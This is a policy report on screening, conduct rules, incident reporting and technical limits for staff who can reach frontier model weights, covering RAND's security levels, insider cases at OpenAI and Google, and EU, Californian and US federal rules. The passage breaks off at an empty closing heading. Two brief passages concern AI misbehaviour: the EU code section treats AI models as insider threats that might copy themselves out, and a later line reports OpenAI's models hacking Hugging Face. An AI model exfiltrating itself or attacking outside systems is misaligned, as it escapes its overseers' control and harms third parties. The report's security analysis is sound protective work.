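# Vetting and Conduct Standards for Staff with Access to Frontier Model Weights

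## Who can reach model weights, and what vetting is for

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model and modify it. Some staff at frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, therefore have an unusual kind of access. One person's theft or mistake can do harm well outside the company, and the company may be unable to undo it. Nuclear plants and laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens give some of their staff similar access, and governments regulate who may have it by requiring employers to screen applicants, setting rules for behaviour, and obliging people to report certain events. Whether such measures suit AI companies, and how far they may reach into private life, are open questions.

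RAND, a US policy research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why weights deserve more protection than other parts of an AI system. Training produces the weights, and press and academic estimates put its cost at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By RAND's estimate, running a finished model costs less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training and needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that engineers choose before training. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

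A developer cannot recall stolen model weights. It can close a customer's account or block a dangerous request, but those controls work only on its own machines, and the stolen copy runs elsewhere. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. That count is based on press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

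An insider who can change weights poses a different danger, which RAND left outside its scope. If the company notices the change and has kept a clean copy, it can restore the original, but it cannot undo what the altered model did in the meantime or reach altered copies on machines it does not control.

### The jobs that carry access

Weight access is the ability to read, copy or change weights, or to give others that ability, including by controlling the machines used for training. Researchers who train and probe models obviously have this access, and RAND notes that many popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals give users the full weights. Infrastructure engineers also have access because they configure the storage, and security engineers because they manage encryption keys and approve the code through which everyone else reaches the weights. RAND considers editing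 that code at least as sensitive as contact with the weights.

Data-centre technicians can touch the machines, and so can people with no technical role. A cleaner with a key to the right room can plant a device that records passwords, as attackers posing as night janitors did at a London bank, according to RAND. Contractors may have access without ever entering the building, for instance as consultants who set up servers or as an outside firm that handles security alerts.

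Some people with the widest access rarely use it. Experts told RAND that certain individuals, including some in legal departments, may hold "break glass" access, which lets them bypass normal controls in an emergency or to meet a legal demand, sometimes with every relevant encryption key. Executives can also order exceptions. RAND lists covert cooperation by an organisation's own leaders as one way weights could leave, so a scheme that vets only engineers would not address that risk.

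### Screening, conduct, notification and technical limits

The word "vetting" often covers several measures. Strictly, it means screening, an inquiry into a person's identity, history and circumstances. In the next step, adjudication, someone decides on stated criteria whether the findings permit access. Under continuous vetting, the checks continue for as long as the person has access. Screening can find only what has left a trace, and the files it produces are a target for theft. RAND notes that attackers based in China used a subcontractor's stolen credential to break into the US Office of Personnel Management, and that the breach affected tens of millions of records from the SF-86, the questionnaire for people who need a US security clearance.

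A conduct standard is a rule on how a person must behave, at work or outside it, to keep a post, a licence or access. A duty to notify is an obligation to tell an employer or regulator about a defined event, such as an arrest or an approach from a foreign government. An employee who promptly reports an arrest has fulfilled the duty to notify, but may still have breached a conduct standard.

Technical limits restrict access without vetting the people who have it. A company can reduce the number of people with access, or adopt a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to carry out or approve a sensitive action. It can also slow down copying. RAND suggests, as one option, limiting each approved researcher to one gigabyte of output a month from the machines that hold the weights. At that rate, one person would need more than 80 years to remove a one-terabyte model, a size that some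 frontier models had already reached in 2024.

That figure overstates the protection, because a compressed or partial copy may still be useful to a thief. RAND therefore advises planners to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller. One person would then need about eight years to take them, and fifty people acting together would need two months. RAND gives fifty as an example of a ceiling on such accounts. A cap on everyone's combined output prevents people from getting around the limit by acting together, and RAND's example is 1 percent of the weights' size per year. But the company still has to trust whoever builds and maintains the cap.

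### Kinds of insider

An insider is anyone an organisation has trusted with access, whether an employee, contractor or supplier. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but they did not all have the same kind of insider in mind.

A planted insider is already working for someone else when they apply. Capable states train candidates in advance, and because many employers select on similar criteria, an agent trained for one target can be used against another. RAND's examples include Marcus Klingberg, deputy head of Israel's Institute of Biological Research, who passed weapons research to the Soviet Union. Screening is the measure aimed most directly at planted insiders, but a competent intelligence service will have prepared the record that the screener reads. Technical limits reduce what an agent who passes screening can take.

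Other insiders join honestly and turn later. Some do it for money. US authorities arrested two Navy sailors in 2023 on charges of passing military information to China for bribes. Others act out of conviction. Cuba recruited Ana Montes, who spied inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade, through her opposition to US policy in Central America. RAND stresses that recruiters need not say whom they work for. They might approach an employee who thinks AI progress is too fast with a scheme that promises to slow it down. A check at hiring cannot detect later recruitment. Continuous vetting might, and a duty to report approaches can work while the employee still regards the contact as innocent. After that, much depends on what colleagues notice. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of convicted employees who had taken material out. In almost 40 percent of cases, people had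 noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. However, the figure covers only known offenders, so it does not show how often loyal staff behave in the same way.

Coercion can start with a threat to the employee or to relatives abroad. It can also start with a small favour, such as copying a harmless-looking file, which the recruiter then threatens to expose. A duty to notify can help the employer learn of the coercion early, but only if staff expect help when they report. Employees who stay silent because they expect dismissal then have to hide their failure to report as well.

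Some employees may act without being recruited, out of revenge or for a cause, and these people have no foreign contact to declare. Conduct standards may catch open warning signs such as threats or repeated breaches of security rules. Screening for opinions would work poorly because it would wrongly flag many employees who criticise their company but would never steal from it. Technical limits have the advantage of not requiring anyone to guess at motives.

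Careless staff account for a large portion of insider risk, according to RAND. At the password company LastPass, attackers got in through a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a patch became available. Training and technical limits address that sort of failure, while background checks have little bearing on it.

### Security levels SL1 to SL5

RAND proposed five security levels for weights. Each corresponds to a class of attacker and includes the measures of the levels below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel, reprints the attacker definitions with the rough size and budget of each operation.

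| Level | Attacker that the level should stop | Main recommendations for staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Basic security training for new employees; access only for relevant groups |
| SL2 | A capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Regular compulsory training; mock phishing attacks; monitoring software on devices that use the internal network |
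| SL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million; also insiders | Background checks for all employees; extensive screening every six months for people with access to weights or sensitive systems; caps on access holders; two approvals for changes to sensitive code |
| SL4 | About 100 specialists with state resources, a year and up to $10 million | A personnel reliability programme for people with direct access; some monitoring of employees; occasional integrity tests; vetting of investors |
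| SL5 | About 1,000 leading experts with state resources, several years and up to $1 billion | No one alone with the system; physical protection and counterintelligence support for senior officials and staff with sensitive access |

SL2 includes staff training but does not address theft by insiders, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights through an output-limited interface, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Experts disagreed sharply about such caps. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorised people falls to roughly the low tens, while others thought a cut of that size unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND considers narrower interfaces a partial solution because they let researchers do their work without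 being able to read the weights.

RAND models its SL4 vetting on the US military's Personnel Reliability Program for people who work with nuclear weapons. It reserves this vetting for staff with direct access and recommends a lighter insider-threat programme for everyone else with internal access. It also recommends integrity tests because some forms seem to deter misconduct, though it concedes that their power to predict misconduct is unclear. At SL5 the company keeps no backup way to recover a lost encryption key, which removes one kind of emergency ("break-glass") access. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024 and thought that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The SL5 Task Force has since proposed a standard with five sensitivity levels for staff, SenL-1 to SenL-5.

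RAND based its security levels on published guidance and interviews with 32 experts, two of them specialists in insider threats, and presents the levels as a guide for security teams rather than a compliance standard. The six-month interval and the caps of 100, 50 and 20 are expert judgements, and no one has measured whether companies that adopt these or RAND's other measures lose fewer secrets.

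### Knowledge that people carry in their heads

Limits on copying are of little use for protecting a secret that someone can pass on in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same method to algorithmic insights, by which they mean the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model he later builds, if he has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

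The twenty experts at the study's workshop ranked human intelligence as the top threat, including indiscretion at conferences and social events. They judged that even amateur attackers could exploit the risk from former employees. The recommended measures follow from these concerns, and at the upper levels they reach much further into private life than anything RAND spelled out for weights. The second of the five insight levels includes exit procedures for departing staff and protection for whistleblowers. The third adds screening of new hires, spot checks and software that flags unusual behaviour. The fourth requires staff to report relationships, obey strict rules on international travel and let the company review what they publish. They must also take holidays, because irregularities tend to surface when the person who usually does the work is away. The fifth involves government clearance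 or an equivalent, further travel restrictions and possibly living quarters on site.

The main structural defence against a planted employee is compartmentalisation: the company divides its insights so that no single person can collect the full set. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit that such agents remain hard to detect, and describe clearances as a more direct but still imperfect answer. Compartments also obstruct research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts largely agreed that strong security is necessary and has major drawbacks, but disagreed over whether the benefit justifies them in a given company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to decide which insights merit protection. That decision depends partly on how long an insight gives an advantage, which can be weeks or years. Restricting a former employee has no security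 purpose once the secret is out of date.

### Six questions for comparing regimes

Nuclear plants, law societies and banks regulate their people for different reasons and in different vocabularies. Six questions make their rules comparable with one another and with proposals for AI companies:

1. Coverage: which people fall under the rules, and does the test depend on job title, employer or actual access?
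2. Checks: what does the screener look at, how often, and on what criteria does someone decide?
3. Private conduct: which behaviour outside work counts, and what nexus, or link to the job, makes it relevant?
4. Notification: who must report which events, to whom, and how soon?
5. Recourse: can a person see the reasons for a refusal and contest it before someone independent?
6. Evidence: what shows that the rules prevent harm, and how many trustworthy people do they exclude?

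RAND's scheme for weights is strongest on coverage, because it ties the rules to what a person can do with the weights. It sets a six-month interval for "extensive screening" but gives no criteria for deciding who passes. Staff must report suspicious activity, but the scheme does not list the events in their own lives that they must disclose or define the private conduct for which someone should lose access. It also provides no appeal for an employee who fails the screening.

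## Insider cases at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Two criminal cases against engineers from leading US AI companies allow a comparison of RAND's recommendations with actual or alleged employee conduct. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, formerly of Google, on charges over confidential information about the company's AI technology. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, formerly of OpenAI, of secretly recording conversations. He has pleaded not guilty to a single charge, and a judge has set his trial for January 2027. Neither case is a proven theft of frontier model weights.

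### The recorder at OpenAI

The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint against Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen whom OpenAI hired in July 2025 as an engineer on its product team. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed the recorder about two days before staff found it. Cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it or join its meetings.

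A routine check turned up the recorder, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 in *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. Prosecutors say cameras filmed Alfozan entering the room on 5 October and looking behind the television. Later that day, security staff found a second, similar device in a bag he had left unattended, according to the Indian newspaper National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

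Prosecutors have since alleged far more recording than the complaint described. *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes their 23 November filing, in which they said investigators had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI during September. They also said his phone held a photograph of what appeared to be confidential terms for a partnership with another company. Antena 3 reported that the recordings ran to more than 160 hours and covered at least one meeting with representatives of a foreign government. If prosecutors are right, the recording began about three weeks before the check that found the two-day-old device.

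Alfozan's Saudi contacts are the main reason the case has drawn national attention. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* describes a memorandum in which prosecutors said he had exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026. The royal, whom they did not name, told him about a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia and urged him to join. Alfozan agreed but said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. OpenAI paid him $385,000 a year and granted him $2.2 million in equity when it hired him.

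He had also booked a one-way flight to Riyadh for 12 October with his wife and infant son, and was due to begin two months of parental leave that month. The wife and son left the day after his arrest. According to prosecutors, the Saudi government had paid for their original tickets, and a Saudi military official rebooked them after the airline cancelled the flight. The defence answered that the official is the wife's brother-in-law, and that she left because of a visa problem and plans to return, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal.

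The indictment of 27 October alleges that Alfozan intercepted oral communications. It contains no count of trade-secret theft or economic espionage, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*. The maximum sentence is five years. Authorities have not shown that any recording reached a foreign government, or that the Saudi state directed or took part in the alleged conduct. Alfozan's lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer and deny that he has special or covert ties to the Saudi government.

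In mid-November the prosecution said it knew of no evidence that Alfozan was a spy, worked for a foreign government or had taken trade secrets, but about a week later a prosecutor told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports both statements, as well as Magistrate Judge Alex Tse's order on 24 November to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. Tse, who had detained him in October as a flight risk, said "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

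The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release. The hearing was set for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The trial is set for 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*), though the defence later said it would seek a delay.

### What a check at hiring could have found

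An ordinary background check would have found little against Alfozan. He had no criminal record, held a degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had worked at Meta, and had been a permanent US resident since September 2020. No one has suggested that his identity or career history was false, so the checks companies use to catch false identities would not have helped.

On 8 February 2025, five months before OpenAI hired Alfozan, the Saudi venture capital firm RAED Ventures announced him as one of its roughly twenty venture partners. This was the one thing worth asking about that a search of public sources would have found. Fortune reported the announcement, and 凤凰网 relayed it in *涉嫌在OpenAI会议室安装录音设备的工程师阿尔福赞身份揭晓* (2026). The firm's website lists a Saudi prince among its partners, according to a New York Times article that the Argentine newspaper La Nación published as *Surgen más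 datos sobre el empleado de OpenAI que puso el micrófono*.

It is less clear what a recruiter should have done with that information. A part-time role at an investment firm is lawful, and Alfozan's was public. OpenAI could have asked him to give it up, or recorded it and asked about it again each year. To refuse him the job, it would have needed a criterion that disqualifies people with such roles, and RAND's scheme does not include one.

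Timing further limits what a hiring check could have found. The recordings prosecutors describe date from September 2026, fourteen months after OpenAI hired him. If he joined to spy, a deeper check in 2025 might have found signs of it. If someone recruited him later, there may have been nothing to find. If he acted out of curiosity, as his lawyers say, a check for foreign ties would have targeted the wrong risk. The public evidence so far does not establish which of these accounts, if any, is true.

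Alfozan might also have fallen outside the extensive screening in RAND's SL3, which applies only to people with access to weights or sensitive systems. He worked on products, and OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). Conversations in a conference room may be worth as much to a competitor as many of the files that access controls protect.

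### What a duty to disclose could have found

Disclosure of outside work and of foreign contacts are both relevant to the case. OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether it allowed staff to hold investment roles, and it did not provide its conflict-of-interest policy. It is therefore unclear whether Alfozan broke a rule, complied with one, or was not subject to one.

Alfozan's contacts with Saudi officials would have been harder to assess under a reporting rule. Prosecutors say that in August and September he was in touch with representatives of the Saudi communications ministry, including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha. But some of his Saudi connections were open. Alswaha attended a roundtable that Alfozan hosted, and in an Arabic-language podcast that September Alfozan described a group of Saudi technology professionals in Silicon Valley who advised Saudi public bodies. Al-Kinani (2026), in *Saudi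 Arabia steps up Silicon Valley push to build AI ecosystem*, reported that Alswaha discussed collaboration with OpenAI's leaders during his September visit. If staff had been required to report every meeting with a foreign official, Alfozan would have been reporting contact with a minister whom OpenAI's leaders were also meeting.

The royal's recruitment effort was the more useful fact, and Alfozan had an obvious reason not to disclose it. An employee who plans to leave once his shares vest gains nothing by telling his employer early, whether or not he intends any harm. A company could require staff to report only offers from foreign governments and people acting for them. It would then have to specify whether the rule covers members of a ruling family who hold no office, and whether it covers state-backed companies.

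A duty to report contacts has two benefits even if people sometimes ignore it, though neither would have kept a recorder out of the conference room. If the rule is clear and an employee conceals a contact it covers, the company can withdraw access for the concealment without having to prove theft. Staff who do report gain a dated record that protects them if the contact later looks suspicious.

### What access limits and monitoring could have stopped

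The measures that worked in this case were physical. Staff inspected the room, and camera footage helped connect the device with a person. More frequent inspections might have shortened the recording, and restricting entry to authorized people might have prevented it. Either measure would have applied equally to engineers, visitors and cleaners, without anyone having to judge their loyalty.

Prosecutors say that Alfozan also repeatedly asked Codex, one of OpenAI's AI tools, about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. He allegedly looked for details of a visit by ministry officials on 9 September and for internal messages about it. Reuters reported in November 2026, in an article republished by NDTV, that he had also used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to attend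 meetings with Saudi ministers.

A company could respond to such searches by raising an alert, but an analyst would then have to decide whether a Saudi engineer asking about Saudi business was spying or merely interested. Alternatively, it could build the tool to return only what each employee's work requires. The searches would then have found little, and no analyst would have had to judge the engineer's motives. Monitoring work accounts would also not cover everything an employee does, since prosecutors allege that Alfozan researched recording devices through his wife's chatbot account.

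Reuters reported that access inside OpenAI extended well beyond this one tool. Five people familiar with the company's practices said anyone who could open its code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job, because OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository. The repository's size and disorder may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on the code-hosting service GitHub and the workplace messaging service Slack, although it has since restricted access to sensitive work. Three people said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools.

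OpenAI disputes part of that account. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the main repository does not contain the model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Reuters' sources are anonymous and some left the company before its recent changes, so their account is better evidence of past practice than of present controls. Still, OpenAI's actions suggest it saw room for improvement. One source said that in August 2026, before anyone found the recorder, the executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure.

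Before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, some OpenAI staff told the company's leaders and board that security was too weak, and several concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo about the risk of Chinese infiltration, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after an outsider had broken in and taken details of the GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the intruder reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, but those channels evidently held valuable details.

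Wide access also makes vetting staff less useful, because an outsider who takes over an employee's account can see whatever that employee can, however strictly the employee was screened. The security firm Hacktron AI told Reuters that in July 2026 three of its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there reached some internal systems, including the main code repository. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had acted to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

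Narrower access conflicts with the open research culture that, according to the same report, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep, partly to attract staff and partly because researchers find ideas in one another's work. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, companies will leave the controls that slow research until last, even where those controls offer the most protection.

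### The Google conviction

US authorities arrested Ding in March 2024 and accused him of stealing thousands of pages of confidential Google material on AI while acting for China. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026, according to Reuters. His case is therefore better established than Alfozan's, in which the central facts remain allegations.

Technical documents of this kind may contain algorithmic insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat as a target in their own right. Vetting only the people who can copy weights would miss many employees who can read these documents.

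The conviction is weak evidence for stricter hiring, because a crime committed during employment does not by itself show that a warning sign existed when Google hired the defendant. A duty to disclose foreign business or outside work would have depended on the honesty of a man later convicted of theft, though it might have exposed a false statement if someone had checked his answers. The quantity of material he took supports setting limits or alerts on bulk removal. Most employees do not remove thousands of pages in an ordinary week, and a company can apply these controls without knowing who is removing the material.

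Almost two years passed between Ding's arrest and the verdict. An employer cannot leave a suspect's access in place for that long, so it has to act on less proof than a court requires. OpenAI dismissed Alfozan on the day of his arrest, before any court had tested the evidence. Suspending his access would have protected the company equally well and let it decide later whether to dismiss him. That option matters most when a court later acquits the employee or prosecutors never bring charges.

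### The danger of hindsight

Some ordinary facts about Alfozan look like warning signs in light of his arrest. He had well-connected acquaintances in his home country, a second role as an investor, an offer of work abroad, unvested shares, and a flight booked around his parental leave. Several of these facts are also true of many Silicon Valley engineers who have never recorded a meeting.

Alfozan's first lawyer, William Pernik, objected to the public focus on his client's birthplace. "Where someone was born is not evidence of anything," he told The National for *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'* (2026). Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, according to the Financial Times. A rule excluding Saudi citizens would therefore have flagged only him at the company, but it would appear perfectly accurate now only because its author already knew whom to look for.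 The Ding charges named China, and the next case may involve a third country or an American with a grievance.

Known cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because they include only people who were caught. An inspection can find a recorder hidden behind a television, but an employee who tells a friend what he heard in meetings he was entitled to attend leaves no device to find. Two cases cannot show how common such leaks are, or whether the people responsible have anything in common with Alfozan or Ding.

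One way to correct for hindsight is to count how many people in the whole workforce a proposed warning sign would have flagged on a date before the alleged offence. Contact with Saudi officials would have flagged the OpenAI leaders who met the minister. Outside investment roles and foreign job offers would probably have flagged many more people, nearly all of them harmless. Repeated searches for meetings unrelated to a person's job would have flagged fewer, though a merely curious employee could easily be among them. Entering an executive meeting room without authority would probably have flagged the fewest, and a security team could have identified them without knowing anyone's nationality, friends or travel plans.

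## Current rules and company practice on vetting AI staff

The most specific official rule on vetting staff at AI companies is a clause in a voluntary European code. California requires large developers to publish how they protect weights from insiders but lets them choose the method, and the US federal government offers to help companies with vetting. Beyond that, each company decides whom to check and how, and outsiders learn about these choices mostly from company statements and press reports.

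### The European code's staff measures

The European Commission (2025) published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models.

Companies that sign the chapter promise "background checks on employees and contractors" who "have or might reasonably obtain read or write access to unreleased model parameters", meaning the weights. The checks also cover people with the same access to "systems that manage the access to such parameters", so a security engineer who manages the encryption keys needs a check even if she never opens the weights. A model that millions of customers use through a website can still have unreleased weights, and the security commitment lasts until the company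 publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

The clause is meant to protect weights from people "attempting to gain work-related access", meaning planted insiders. It does not specify what a check must examine, whether the company must repeat it, or which findings should bar a person. Either a quick search of criminal records or an inquiry lasting months might satisfy the wording. The clause also gives no guidance on private conduct and provides no appeal for someone who fails.

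The same list requires companies to check training data for signs of tampering and to train staff to recognise and report insider threats. Companies must also run models in isolated environments so that they cannot copy themselves out. That requirement belongs with the staff measures because the code's definition of insider threats includes AI models, alongside senior managers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

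The chapter also requires companies to reduce the number of people who can reach weights without going through a hardened interface, and to review who has authorisation at least every six months. Companies must restrict entry to data centres and other sensitive workplaces and inspect those sites for unauthorised people or devices. An inspection of that kind found the recorder at OpenAI, but the rule is meant to protect machines that hold weights and would probably not cover an executive conference room.

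The chapter also calls for "periodic personnel integrity testing" to confirm that the insider measures work, but does not define the term. A company could send employees a staged request to copy weights, which would test whether they follow procedure under pressure. It could instead give them a questionnaire about honesty, though it is less clear what that would reveal.

The code draws on RAND's work and cites its report as relevant guidance. Signatories must plan for an outside attacker with about ten professionals, several months and up to €1 million, which closely matches the attacker in RAND's SL3. But the code's staff measures are lighter than SL3's. It requires background checks only for people with actual or likely access, not all employees, and its six-month review covers the list of authorised people, not their history or circumstances. The code goes further on integrity tests, which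 RAND recommends only from SL4.

Signatories may replace the listed measures with alternatives that achieve the same objective. A company could therefore drop background checks if it showed that other controls protect the weights equally well from a planted employee. It would have to justify the choice in a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The AI Office normally receives that report without redactions, while the public gets at most a summary from which the company may remove sensitive details. The security commitment does not apply to any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download.

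### Who signed, and what the signature means

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the staff measures. Meta is not on the list, and the law firm UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025) reports that it announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign. TechInformed noted that no China-based developer was among the early signatories.

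A company that declines to sign the code must still comply with the AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. Meta can show compliance by other means, although UGGC Avocats reported that the Commission had announced stricter checks on companies outside the code. EU law therefore requires Meta to secure its weights but does not prescribe any particular check on the people who handle them. Signatories are expected to comply by running background checks, though they may use substitutes.

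The AI Office could not enforce these obligations until 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Enforcement is only months old, and no public decision yet shows what background checks the AI Office would accept as adequate.

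### California and New York

California was the first US state to pass a law specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The law requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must also describe the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

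In SB 53, the word "internal" brings employees within the law, and "modification" covers an insider who sabotages a model without stealing it. But the duty is to describe the developer's practices, and the law sets no minimum for background checks or technical limits. A developer might rely on background checks, strict technical limits or both. The legislature said in the act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that it intended to create more transparency.

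Publishing the framework has some value even without a minimum standard, because developers must update it at least once a year and readers can see when a company drops a promise. But a detailed account of vetting would also help anyone trying to pass it under false pretences, so companies have a legitimate reason to be vague.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, builds on California's approach. It also relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports and does not prescribe how to vet staff. For a company already covered in California, the main practical difference is a shorter reporting deadline.

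### Reporting events and reporting people

All three regimes require the company to report certain incidents to a public authority. The European deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Regime | Event | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including removal of model weights | 5 days |
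| EU code | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Safety incident | 72 hours |

California's incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. European reports go to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. A company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then submit a final report within 60 days.

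The regimes differ most over theft. The code treats the removal of weights by an "unauthorised actor" as a reportable breach in itself, whereas SB 53 counts unauthorised access to weights or their removal as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an engineer sold a copy of the weights to a foreign company, the developer might therefore have to report it to the EU within five days, but not to California until someone was hurt. The code does not settle whether an employee who is allowed to read the weights, but misuses that permission to take them out of the building, counts as an unauthorised actor.

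None of these rules requires anyone to notify a regulator about an individual's conduct alone. An arrest, an approach from a foreign intelligence service, a failed background check or a dismissal for breaking security rules does not trigger a report. A European incident report must set out the chain of events and the root cause, so it may describe what an employee did. But only an incident triggers this report, so an employee caught before doing any damage would probably not appear in one.

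OpenAI would probably have had nothing to report under any of the three regimes about the alleged secret recordings of its executives. The case, as alleged, involves no stolen weights, physical harm or model failure. Alfozan's alleged searches with an internal AI tool might count as indirect involvement of a model, which the code covers, but they fall far short of a serious cybersecurity breach. By contrast, OpenAI did notify the EU under the AI Act after its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Euractiv.

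Developers have no duty to report individuals, which matters because AI staff change employers often. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes frequent moves between companies and lawsuits over files that departing employees allegedly took. A developer that dismisses someone for mishandling weights need not tell any authority, and the next developer has no official record to consult. A duty to report would create such a record, but it could also spread an unproven accusation against someone throughout a small industry. SB 53 and the European code do protect reports that employees make about their company.

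### Federal help for willing companies

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, mainly covers military and intelligence agencies' use of AI. One paragraph, on the security of private developers, gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing threat intelligence, holding joint exercises and improving protection for data centres.

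Vetting is therefore an optional part of a voluntary arrangement, and the law firm Crowell & Moring also reads the partnerships as voluntary. The memorandum does not explain what the assistance would consist of. An agency could advise a company on designing its own checks, or it could compare applicants' names with intelligence files that no company can see. Checks against those files would be much more useful against a planted agent with a clean public record, but they would also be harder to contest, because a rejected applicant might never learn that the government had supplied the reason. The memorandum offers such applicants no remedy and, like most presidential orders, states that it creates no enforceable rights.

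Another passage in the memorandum could affect access to weights more directly. It requires national security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system on which US forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier would need to tightly control which employees can change that system, though the memorandum does not require it to vet them. The government can enforce the condition by ending contracts, and the memorandum directs agencies to do so when a company repeatedly acts against its policies. Neither pressure would apply to a developer that does no national security work. By contrast, when the government used export law against Anthropic the same month over its foreign staff, compliance was compulsory.

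On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "Super Intelligence". The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The Associated Press described it as a form of self-policing that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could include staff vetting in its internal controls, and an auditor could then examine it, but nothing in that description requires either step.

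### What companies say they do

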